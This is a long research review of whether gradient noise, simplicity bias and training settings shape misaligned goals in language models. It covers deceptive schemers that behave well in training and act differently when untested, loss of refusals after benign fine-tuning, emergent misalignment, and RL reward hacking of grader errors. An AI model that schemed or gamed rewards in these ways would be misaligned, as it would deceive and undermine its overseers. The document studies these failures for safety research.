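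Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, a solution that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times more likely to be found. Carlsmith also notes that if selection for simplicity were very strong and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. He doubts this, partly because he thinks the path training takes probably matters.

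Hubinger also considers the path training takes. If a model already pursues a rough substitute for the intended goal and understands how its training works, a small change could turn the substitute into a long-term goal. The model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its performance would improve immediately. Gradient noise could matter more here because it can send similar runs down different paths, though it could as easily move a run away from deception as towards it.

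### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

If we draw a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit the training data, the share of those networks that compute a given function is that function's *Bayesian posterior* probability. If SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities, then the architecture and the data determine what a network learns, and gradient noise hardly matters. Wentworth describes the idea that SGD has its own bias as essentially the opposite view.

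In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training finds functions about as often as their Bayesian posterior probability predicts. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks for each comparison, and treated each way of labelling a small test set, usually 100 images, as a separate function. For several architectures and optimizers, they found a strong correlation between how often training produced a function and that function's estimated posterior probability. Hubinger cites this work as evidence that the path of training matters little.

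Training settings still had some effect. With Adam on handwritten digits, the average test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better.

The match became much weaker when 20% of the training labels were random. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so about three quarters of the networks had learned functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. Human ratings also contain errors and disagreements, so the close match on clean digits may not hold for models trained on those ratings.

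There is a theoretical reason to expect a match, but it requires a kind of noise that SGD doesn't have. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that if the noise were isotropic and equally strong everywhere, SGD would in the long run visit weights with probability proportional to

e^(−C/T)

where C is the total loss including any weight penalty and T is proportional to the noise strength. At T = 1, this is the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, found that SGD can approximate the posterior if the experimenter chooses the learning rate, batch size and any rescaling of the gradient appropriately.

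This argument fails when the noise is anisotropic. If the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the posterior has 100 times as much variance in the flatter direction. But if the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, SGD has the same variance in both. In directions with zero curvature, the loss doesn't constrain the posterior, but this kind of noise is zero, so SGD stops moving along them.

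In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace (2024) studied toy loss landscapes with a line of minima that contains one especially flat point. As the data grew, the posterior concentrated at that point. SGD also moved towards it if there was still noise across the line, but otherwise got stuck wherever it reached the line.

In the solvable model of *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, SGD ends up on a set of weights so thin that its posterior probability is zero. The network may still compute the same function as one drawn from the posterior. In the two-weight network that computes u·w·x, for example, unequal pairs in the posterior can have the same product as SGD's balanced pair. Mingard and colleagues compared functions, and they usually stopped training as soon as a network fitted the data, long before SGD could settle into a stable distribution.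 Anisotropic noise therefore undermines the theoretical explanation for their result, but not the result. Mingard and colleagues suggest that functions which take up more of the weight space are easier to reach first.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a middle position, arguing that late in training SGD approximates a posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. But they assume large batches and replace the direction-dependent noise with a single number at each location, which removes most of the anisotropy at issue here.

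### From frequency to values

Even if we knew the bias of training exactly, we would still have to work out what it implies for a model's goals. Quintin Pope raised this problem in a 2022 post in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*. Many formal results use the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the network's output on every other input. Researchers can use it to calculate which functions a network learns easily. These are often low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. Pope remarks that it is easy to rank functions by frequency, but not by how much learning them would incline a network towards liking geese. Nor is it easy to rank them by how much learning them would incline a network towards deception.

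His later essay with Belrose nevertheless uses frequency as evidence against scheming. They argue that a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested, and that networks are biased against such abrupt changes. But language models routinely learn such changes. For example, "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word and need very different answers. If a model has a clear internal feature for "this is a test", its behaviour can vary smoothly with that feature and still change sharply with the text.

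Pope's own suggestion is more promising. He proposes measuring the kernel in pretrained language models, because it adapts to the task during training. In these models, meaningful behaviours may have become easy to learn and easier to describe. He had found no study that tried this.

### What experiments would have to show

To support Wentworth's argument, an experimenter could build two models that give the same answers in training but pursue different goals elsewhere, and check whether one has less gradient noise. If so, varying artificial noise while keeping the average gradient the same should change how often each goal appears, and reversing the difference in noise should reverse the effect. The runs should end with a noise-free period at the same loss, because the golden-path experiments showed that some effects of noise disappear when the noise is removed.

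To test the simplicity argument, experimenters would first have to choose a measure of complexity. They could then train many models on tasks where several goals earn full reward, and make the intended goal more complex in some tasks than in others. If the argument is right, models should learn wrong goals more often as the intended goal gets more complex. Evidence for deception would also have to show that the models behaved well in training for the sake of another goal. Experiments on reward-seeking test the related question of whether models behave well for the sake of the reward.

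To test the Bayesian view, experimenters could fine-tune many copies of a small model and record their answers to prompts that bring different goals into conflict. If the view is right, each pattern of answers should appear about as often among these copies as among models made by randomly changing the starting weights and keeping only those that fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Changing the shape of the gradient noise should have little effect on how often each pattern appears.

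To support Pope's proposal, researchers would need to measure a pretrained model's kernel, predict which of two behaviours the model will learn from data that fit both, and then fine-tune it. The prediction would have to hold for something like honesty, even where a lie would earn more reward, and not just for topics or writing style.

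## Fine-tuning experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment

Arguments about a model's goals are hard to test directly, but fine-tuning experiments can test whether the settings of a training run change how a language model behaves afterwards. Most of these experiments study either the loss of refusals after training on harmless data or emergent misalignment.

### Refusals lost on harmless data

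Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions and found that they then refused less often. One pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, raised the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. These runs used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate generally weakened safety more. Qi and colleagues suggested that larger and less stable updates might move the model further from its safety training, in which case both gradient noise and the distance the model moves would play a part.

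Two years later, Kim, Kwak and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned the same model on Dolly and then gave it 520 harmful requests. With their default settings, 83 of the responses (15.96%) were harmful. They then tried lower learning rates, larger batches and more *gradient accumulation*, which means combining the gradients of several batches before taking a step. They also made more passes through the data, because these changes slow learning. The best combination gave 24 harmful responses (4.62%), so lower noise went with more refusals.

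The better-tuned model scored 4.89 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following with scores from 1 to 10, compared with 4.46 for the default run, so it hadn't simply learned less. On Alpaca, better tuning reduced harmful responses from 18.46% to 8.08%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.67.

A wider comparison on models trained with Dolly included jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and complicated but harmless prompts:

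| Training method | Harmful responses, direct requests | Harmful responses, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Gradient clipping | 9.62% | 50.00% | 73.33% |
| LoRA | 3.72% | 44.40% | 73.33% |
| Weight averaging | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00% |

Better settings helped much more with direct harmful requests than with jailbreaks, and they lowered the score on harmless prompts, so part of the improvement may be a general reluctance to answer. A model that refuses 95% of direct harmful requests but only half of the disguised ones also doesn't have a value in the sense used here, because its tendency to refuse doesn't hold across wordings.

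Kim and colleagues used a crude measure for direct requests. They counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase from a list that included "I cannot" and "illegal", so a harmful answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. A second measure, GPT-4o's rating of harmfulness from 1 to 5, moved in the same direction, from an average of 1.59 to 1.34.

The default run was also a weak baseline. It used the recommended learning rate, but its batches of 16 examples (8 on each of two processors) were an eighth of the recommended size. Some of the gain from larger batches may simply come from being closer to the recommended settings.

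### Noise or distance

In a language model without batch normalization, accumulating gradients over four batches gives the same step as one batch four times as large. The batch-size and gradient-accumulation results are therefore the same result obtained in two ways, with the same weakness.

In the simple model of Adam used earlier, quadrupling the batch size and training for two passes instead of one, at the same learning rate, leaves the average movement unchanged and halves the accumulated noise variance. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of passes, at the original batch size, has the same two effects. Such a comparison would isolate the noise if the average movement really matched. But Kim and colleagues added passes to make up for slower learning and judged the result by MT-Bench, and two models can have similar scores even if their weights have moved quite different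 distances.

Noise also increases the distance the weights move. After k steps at learning rate η, the random part of a weight's movement is about η√k, while the systematic part is kη times the ratio of the weight's true gradient to its noise. One pass through Dolly's 14,400 examples in batches of 16 takes 900 steps, so the random part is larger for any weight whose true gradient is less than a thirtieth of the noise. Noise might therefore weaken refusals by moving the weights further, which is how Sclocchi and colleagues explained its effects in image networks.

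A test by Kim and colleagues allows a rough check of this idea. They added Gaussian noise to a model's weights and found that refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while the MT-Bench score declined only slowly. By the estimate above, a learning rate of 0.00002 would move each weight randomly by about 0.0006 in one pass and 0.0019 in ten. If that movement were equally large in all directions, it would probably be too small to eliminate refusals by itself. However, the fine-tuned model lost only some of its refusals, so a smaller disturbance might have been enough. The estimate suggests that either the systematic movement caused most of the loss or the noise was strongest in directions that affect refusals.

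Another of their tests averaged the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones, which halved the weights' movement in every direction without changing the training run. This brought harmful responses below 3% and left the MT-Bench score fairly steady. The training steps had been as noisy as before, so the improvement does not require less noisy training. Across their runs, models whose weights had changed more also tended to give more harmful responses.

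The distance the weights move from their starting point doesn't fully explain the harmful responses either. A penalty on large weight changes reduced harmful responses only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca, though it lowered the MT-Bench score on both. At a reduced learning rate, longer training cut harmful responses from 15.56% to 8.56%, even though it involves more noisy steps and gives the weights more time to move away from their starting point.

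The data mattered at least as much as the settings. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions, the model gave no harmful responses, and after 50,000 examples, 0.19% of its responses were harmful. When noise dominates, each Adam step is about the same size whatever the data, so at the same settings these runs should have had at least as much random movement as the runs on Dolly. Noise of that strength evidently could not remove refusals without a contribution from the data. Kim and colleagues checked whether ORCA resembles safety training data, and found it only slightly more similar to such data than Dolly or Alpaca.

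### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights over many steps is a standard way to reduce the effect of gradient noise, because random movements in different directions partly cancel. Kim and colleagues report that, without extra safety data, a running average of the weights cut harmful responses to 2.70% after fine-tuning on Dolly in their main comparison, and to 3.08% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In two other models with about 3 billion parameters, it cut harmful responses from 63.46% to 3.08% (Qwen2.5) and from 49.04% to 1.54% (Phi-3).

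The printed formula doesn't explain these results. After each step, it sets

average = a × previous average + (1 − a) × current weights

and the best trade-off came at a = 0.25. The final average then consists of 75% the latest weights, 19% those from the step before and 5% those from two steps before. After ten steps, the original model's share is less than one in a million. Such a short average removes almost none of the noise accumulated over hundreds of steps, and it keeps almost nothing of the original model.

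The results for other values of a are also puzzling. With a = 0.01, the average is 99% the latest weights and should behave almost exactly like the ordinary fine-tuned model, but its rate of harmful responses was 10.19%, compared with 15.96% for the ordinary model. Either the experiments used a different rule, perhaps one that pulls the weights back towards the original model, or the rate can vary by several percentage points from run to run. The tables give only one number for each method, so they can't rule out variation between runs. With a = 0.4, harmful responses fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29, which looks more like the result of staying too close to the original model than of averaging away noise.

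### Direction as well as distance

Two models can move equally far from their starting weights but differ in how safe they remain. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get an "alignment direction". The aligned model stayed safe over a wide range when they moved its weights along this direction, but its safety declined quickly when they moved them in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful examples would take them. They call this long, narrow region in which the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin".

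Adding a penalty on movement away from the alignment direction reduced harmful outputs from 17.6% to 4.0% when a tenth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, and left accuracy on the intended task at 84.3%. This result is a good reason to study the shape of gradient noise. If the noise during fine-tuning is stronger across the narrow side of the basin than along it, this anisotropy could affect refusals even when the total noise is small. Testing this would require measuring the noise covariance in both directions.

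Choosing fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict less with safety training reduces the damage to refusals but does not prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned one model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with its safety training. The model then gave harmful responses to 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83% without this selection. The figure stayed above 52% in every model tested. The paper concludes that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that general drift is enough to cause it.

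Harmfulness may not consistently rise or fall as batch size increases. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20 in runs on 100 selected examples.

A cleaner experiment would keep the learning rate and number of steps fixed and change only the noise, for example with the two-batch method that Li and colleagues used for image networks. With Adam, changing only the noise would still change the average movement, because stronger noise enlarges the denominator of the update. The experimenter would have to compute the denominator from the unaltered gradients, or use plain SGD.

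### Emergent misalignment in twelve open models

In the original emergent misalignment experiment, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then began to express harmful views on unrelated questions. Training on examples of reward hacking can have a similar effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the insecure-code result for GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model trained with LoRA for one pass through 5,400 code examples, which took 43 steps at a batch size of 128.

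Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so a second copy of each model was fine-tuned on secure code as a control. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. Emergent misalignment is measured as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

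Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant gap on both random seeds, and three showed one on only one of the two:

| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
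| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The two models that were consistently affected both have more than 200 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate separately, using standard rules of thumb, so differences between models may reflect learning rate as well as size.

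### What seeds reveal about noise

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. These usually include the order of the examples, which determines the gradient noise at each step, and the starting values of the small matrices that LoRA adds. If two seeds give different results, the cause could be the order of the examples, the starting values or the random sampling of answers in the test.

For the three models in the middle group, it isn't clear that the seeds differed at all. "Significant on one seed only" can describe two similar results on opposite sides of the significance threshold. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. Its two gaps differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so chance variation in the test could easily explain the difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed's p-value missed the threshold by 0.001.

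Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was classed as unaffected, differed more clearly between seeds. Its gap was 0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other, each with a standard error of less than 0.2 if every completion counts as independent. The difference of 0.7 is nearly three times its own standard error. Training randomness probably did change this model's answers slightly, in opposite directions on the two seeds.

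The most suggestive difference between seeds is whether a model finished learning to write insecure code before it became less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had fully learned to write insecure code by step 20, before its truthfulness measurably declined. On the other, the decline began after step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar contrast between its two seeds. The seeds may have sent training down different paths, but the timing depends on when a noisy measurement crosses a threshold, and with two runs per model it is hard to rule out chance.

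Even a well-established difference between seeds would not show that the strength or shape of gradient noise matters. Every run of a model used the same batch size and learning rate, so different seeds gave different samples from roughly the same noise distribution. Agreement between seeds would not show that noise is irrelevant either, because noise could push all runs in the same direction, as in stochastic collapse.

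A test of noise strength would need several seeds at each of several noise levels. DeepSeek-V3.1's two gaps differ by 1.36 points, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of very roughly 1 point. With two runs per noise level, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1 point, so an effect would have to be about 2 points to be detectable. With 16 runs per level, about 0.7 points would be enough. Using the same LoRA starting values in every run would rule out differences in those values as an explanation.

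### Stopping early and training more gently

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints regularly during training and found the last one at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse aligned than the secure copy. In the seven runs that ended misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by that checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the runs. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-V3.1, which had learned 93.3% of the task on one seed and all of it on the other after only 8 of 40 steps.

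A checkpoint without a significant gap may still be somewhat misaligned. Llama-3.1-70B ended its first run with a gap of 0.99 points, which would not have been significant on this test. But for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose final gaps were 3.06 and 4.42 points, most of the misalignment clearly came after the model had learned the task.

Stopping early doesn't change the noise in each step, so these results show that the amount of training matters at a given batch size and learning rate. They are also weak evidence that accumulated noise is not the main cause. At a constant learning rate, a run that stops after 8 of 40 steps has made 20% of the full run's movement from the average gradient but about 45% of its movement from noise, because movement from noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If noise were the main cause, stopping early should have helped less than it did. This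 calculation assumes that the average gradient stays roughly constant, which is doubtful for a model that learns its task within those 8 steps.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early and instead lowered its learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the secure and insecure copies shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. With an optimizer like Adam and the same number of steps, this change would shrink both the average and the random movement of the weights to about 3% of their former size. The shorter distance the weights moved could therefore explain the result as easily as the reduced noise. The result also suggests that the default learning rate was far higher than this task needed.

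Early stopping worked much less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour under test. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models had significantly lower alignment scores. The last safe checkpoint came, on average, after 38.6% of the fall in training loss, and no model reached 90% without becoming misaligned. These figures exaggerate the contrast with code, because they measure progress by training loss, whereas the 93% figure for code measures skill on new examples. A model can master a task while its training loss is still well above its final value.

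Stopping training early can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time under several such instructions, nearly as often as the fully trained model (52–53%) and about twice as often as the control (21–27%). A study of noise that used only ordinary prompts could therefore miss differences in how easily a prompt brings out harmful behaviour, because models that differ in this way can look equally well aligned in ordinary tests.

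### Learning-rate schedules at similar loss

If a lower learning rate reduces misalignment, this may be because the model has learned less from the harmful data. Comparing models at matched loss can check this, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, each lasting about 300 steps. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly. They hoped that some schedule would lead to a different minimum, where the model gives risky financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

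According to its conference abstract, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules and found none that gave better alignment at similar or lower training loss. Runs with lower training loss were generally worse aligned. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour and 0.51 on 200 questions of the kind users commonly ask.

To look for exceptions, Zhang and colleagues defined the *Max Score Difference* as the largest difference in alignment score between any two runs where the higher-scoring run also had the lower training loss. Suppose run A has a loss of 1.10 and a score of 40, run B has 1.12 and 38, and run C has 1.20 and 45. A has a lower loss than B and scores 2 points higher, so that pair counts. C has the highest score but also the highest loss, so no pair with C counts, and the Max Score Difference is 2. A large value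 would suggest that some schedule had found a better solution.

On scores from 0 to 100, the measure shrank as the number of test questions grew:

| Number of questions | Harmfulness questions | General user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.43 | 9.91 |
| 50 | 9.08 | 6.95 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| 200 | not tested | 4.13 |
| 320 | 1.49 | not tested |

We would expect this pattern if the differences were mostly measurement error. The largest difference among many pairs of models is above zero even when all the models are equally well aligned. If 29 equal models had scores with a random error of 1 point, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 4 points. The original 24 questions used to study emergent misalignment gave a difference of 16 to 17 points, so someone who relied on them alone could easily have concluded that one schedule was better when it wasn't.

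The measure can also miss a real effect. Suppose run A has a loss of 1.100 and a score of 30, and run B has a loss of 1.101 and a score of 45. B is far better aligned at practically the same loss, but the pair doesn't count because B's loss is slightly higher. Fitting a curve through all the runs and measuring how far each lies from it would avoid this problem. On the general questions, a correlation of 0.51 means that a linear fit on training loss explains only about a quarter of the variation between runs. Measurement error may account for much of the rest, but the schedules could account for some of it.

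The test also covered a limited range of noise. The example training curves come from runs with learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, and cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had almost identical curves, so the 29 schedules amount to far fewer distinct conditions. On the harmfulness questions, the average alignment score was only 18.4 out of 100, which left little room for one schedule to do much worse than another.

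Still, this is the best evidence of its kind here, and it points towards the golden path. The cyclic schedules of Jastrzębski and colleagues led an image network to a flatter minimum at nearly the same loss. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable effect on alignment, but they left measuring sharpness to future work, so their schedules may have led to minima that differed in sharpness but produced the same behaviour.

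Different learning-rate schedules can also produce the same average movement but different amounts of noise. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by limiting changes in selected internal features, includes such a pair. Its single-pass runs lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.000075 to zero, and its longer runs kept it at 0.0000375. Over the first pass, the learning rates add up to the same total. With Adam, the accumulated noise variance depends on the squares of the learning rates, so it is a third larger under the falling schedule. The paper changed the schedule to keep update sizes comparable and draws no conclusions from the difference. Its main finding from the longer runs is that misalignment eventually returned despite the limits on internal features.

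### Differences that come from the data

Even a matched-loss comparison can mislead if the datasets differ superficially. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase and recovered after about 40 examples of safe advice. It stayed aligned in the third phase, as though the order of training had made it resistant to misalignment.

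Answer length turned out to be the explanation. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again. They measured misalignment on eight questions with 50 answers each, so one percentage point corresponds to four answers. A study comparing batch sizes or optimizers on such a test would need many runs with the same data, since the optimizer can also affect which features a model learns first and how it responds to something as simple as length.

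## Reinforcement-learning experiments on reward hacking and sycophancy

In the fine-tuning experiments above, the answers a model trained on were fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model's answers are sampled randomly, which adds gradient noise that remains even if every step uses every prompt.

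### Noise from the model's own answers

The usual gradient estimate subtracts the average reward from a sampled answer's reward and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a single weight equals the log-odds of A. The grader gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If the model answers A with probability p, the estimate is (1 − p)² when the sampled answer is A and p² when it is B. The average estimate is p(1 − p).

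At p = 0.5, both answers give an estimate of 0.25, so there is no noise. At p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.98 one time in a hundred and 0.0001 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about ten times its average, and even an average over 64 answers has more noise than signal. Sampling noise is therefore largest relative to the signal when an answer is rare, as reward hacks usually are at first.

If the model happens to try a hack early and earns a reward, the hack becomes more likely, so later batches contain more of it and can reinforce it further. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this feedback, because its data don't depend on the weights.

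Many of the experiments below use GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. A group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes no learning signal. If a hack appears in 1% of answers, 92% of groups of eight contain no hack.

### A wrong answer that many prompts share

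Experimenters can remove sampling noise if a model has so few possible answers that they can compute the probability of each. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, did this with a transformer of about 100,000 weights that multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9. The task has 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99. In all but one set of runs, each training step used the exact average gradient over all answers to all prompts, so there was no gradient noise.

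The grader accepted the right answer to each prompt and also one wrong answer. In one version each prompt had its own wrong answer, and in another all 64 prompts accepted the same one, so the grader made equally many errors in both. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. The table shows how much this share changed over 400 steps, averaged over ten seeds:

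| Training | Learning rate | Change, separate wrong answers | Change, shared wrong answer | Final reward, shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| GRPO, sampled answers | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
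| GRPO, sampled answers | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| GRPO, sampled answers | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| Plain SGD, exact gradient | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 0.987 |
| Plain SGD, exact gradient | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | 0.906 |

With a shared wrong answer, raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased the change in hacking from +0.028 to +0.600. The reward was 1.000 at both learning rates, so the faster runs did not hack more simply because they had learned more of what the grader rewarded. This is reinforcement learning's equivalent of a matched-loss comparison. Because these runs had no gradient noise, they show that a training setting can strongly affect how much a model hacks without it.

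Sharing matters because the same weights produce the answers to all the prompts. Suppose a fraction u of prompts accept a certain wrong answer, and the model earns a reward on a fraction V of its answers. On a prompt that accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average. On a prompt that rejects it, its reward is V below average. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and a push on one prompt carries over equally to all the others, the total push is proportional to

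u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At the start of training, V was about 0.475, so the push was about +0.5 for an answer accepted for every prompt and about −0.5 for one accepted for only one prompt. As V rises, an answer accepted for most but not all prompts can gain probability and then lose it. Li and colleagues found that influences outside this formula were about as strong as those within it, so the formula gives a likely direction but not an exact threshold.

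In their best test of the explanation, each prompt had its own copy of the transformer, so nothing learned on one prompt could affect another. Hacking then hardly depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When all 64 prompts shared it, hacking fell by 0.090 and the copies reached 95.9% true accuracy.

The formula doesn't include the learning rate, so it doesn't explain the jump between 0.001 and 0.003. Every run took 400 steps, so a higher learning rate meant both longer steps and more total movement. Longer training at 0.001 would probably not have had the same effect, because the model already earned almost the full reward and had little left to learn from. This suggests that the longer steps caused the jump, although Adam enlarges small gradients and could have kept the weights moving in a longer run at 0.001.

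Plain SGD also led to strong hacking. At a learning rate of 0.3, the model gave the shared wrong answer to almost every prompt, and its true accuracy fell to zero. This fits the earlier experiments on update geometry, in which gradient descent favoured the intended rule, a route shared by all examples, over separate routes for each example. In this experiment, the shared route is a single wrong answer that receives full reward on every prompt.

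At a learning rate of 0.001, hacking rose by 0.623 with sampled answers and by only 0.028 with exact gradients. This difference may not be due to noise, because the sampled runs also divided by each group's standard deviation. The division multiplies the gradient by about 3 in a group with one rewarded answer out of eight, but only by 2 in a group with four, so it shifts weight towards prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Isolating the noise would require sampling answers without this division, or including the division in the exact gradient. Hacking was also strong in the exact runs at a learning rate of 0.003, so strong hacking doesn't require noise.

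Differences between seeds are not good evidence of noise either. In the ten exact runs at 0.001 with a shared wrong answer, the final share of hacking ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, even though the seeds changed only the initial weights and the choice of wrong answer. A similar spread in a large language model would be easy to mistake for the effect of noisy gradients.

The choice of which grader errors to fix also mattered more at a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues gave a grader both kinds of error and compared two repairs, one that removed the shared wrong answer and one that removed the same number of separate errors. True accuracy was higher after removing the shared answer, by 8 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003. The model earned at least 97.3% of the possible reward in all these runs, so developers could not have detected the problem from the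 reward alone.

Keeping the model close to its starting point can stop training from reducing hacking. With separate wrong answers, hacking fell by 0.104, but a strong penalty on changes to the model's answers left it unchanged and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. This happened because the penalty prevented training from unlearning the wrong answers.

These results all come from a tiny model that was deliberately taught the wrong answers in 3% of its initial training data, whereas a real language model has to discover its hacks itself.

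### Accumulated drift or accumulated noise

Nobody can compute a language model's exact gradient over all possible answers, but experimenters can test how failures depend on the batch size and learning rate. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) derived different predictions for failures that come from steady movement in one direction (drift) and those that come from accumulated noise.

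Let b be the number of answers in each step, η the learning rate, g the length of the average gradient, and σ the strength of the noise from a single answer. As in the derivation of the square-root rule, the average movement per Adam step is η√b·g/σ when noise dominates, and the length of the random movement is about η at any batch size. Suppose training fails once the weights have moved a distance D.

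Steady movements add up, so drift reaches D after k = Dσ/(η√b·g) steps. Each step uses b answers, so the number of answers before failure is

N = kb = (Dσ/g) · √b/η

Random movements partly cancel and cover only about η√k after k steps. Noise therefore reaches D after k = D²/η² steps, or

N = D² · b/η²

Halving the learning rate η doubles the number of answers before failure if drift is the cause, and quadruples it if noise is the cause. Both laws predict no change if the batch size b is quadrupled and η is doubled, as the square-root rule prescribes, so an experiment that only follows this rule can't distinguish drift from noise.

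*Two Clocks* trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO. Across 21 runs without the usual limit on how far each token's probability may change, the number of answers per step varied by a factor of 32 and the learning rate by a factor of nearly 6. Eighteen of these runs failed, meaning that their accuracy fell below half its previous best or their gradients stayed abnormally large.

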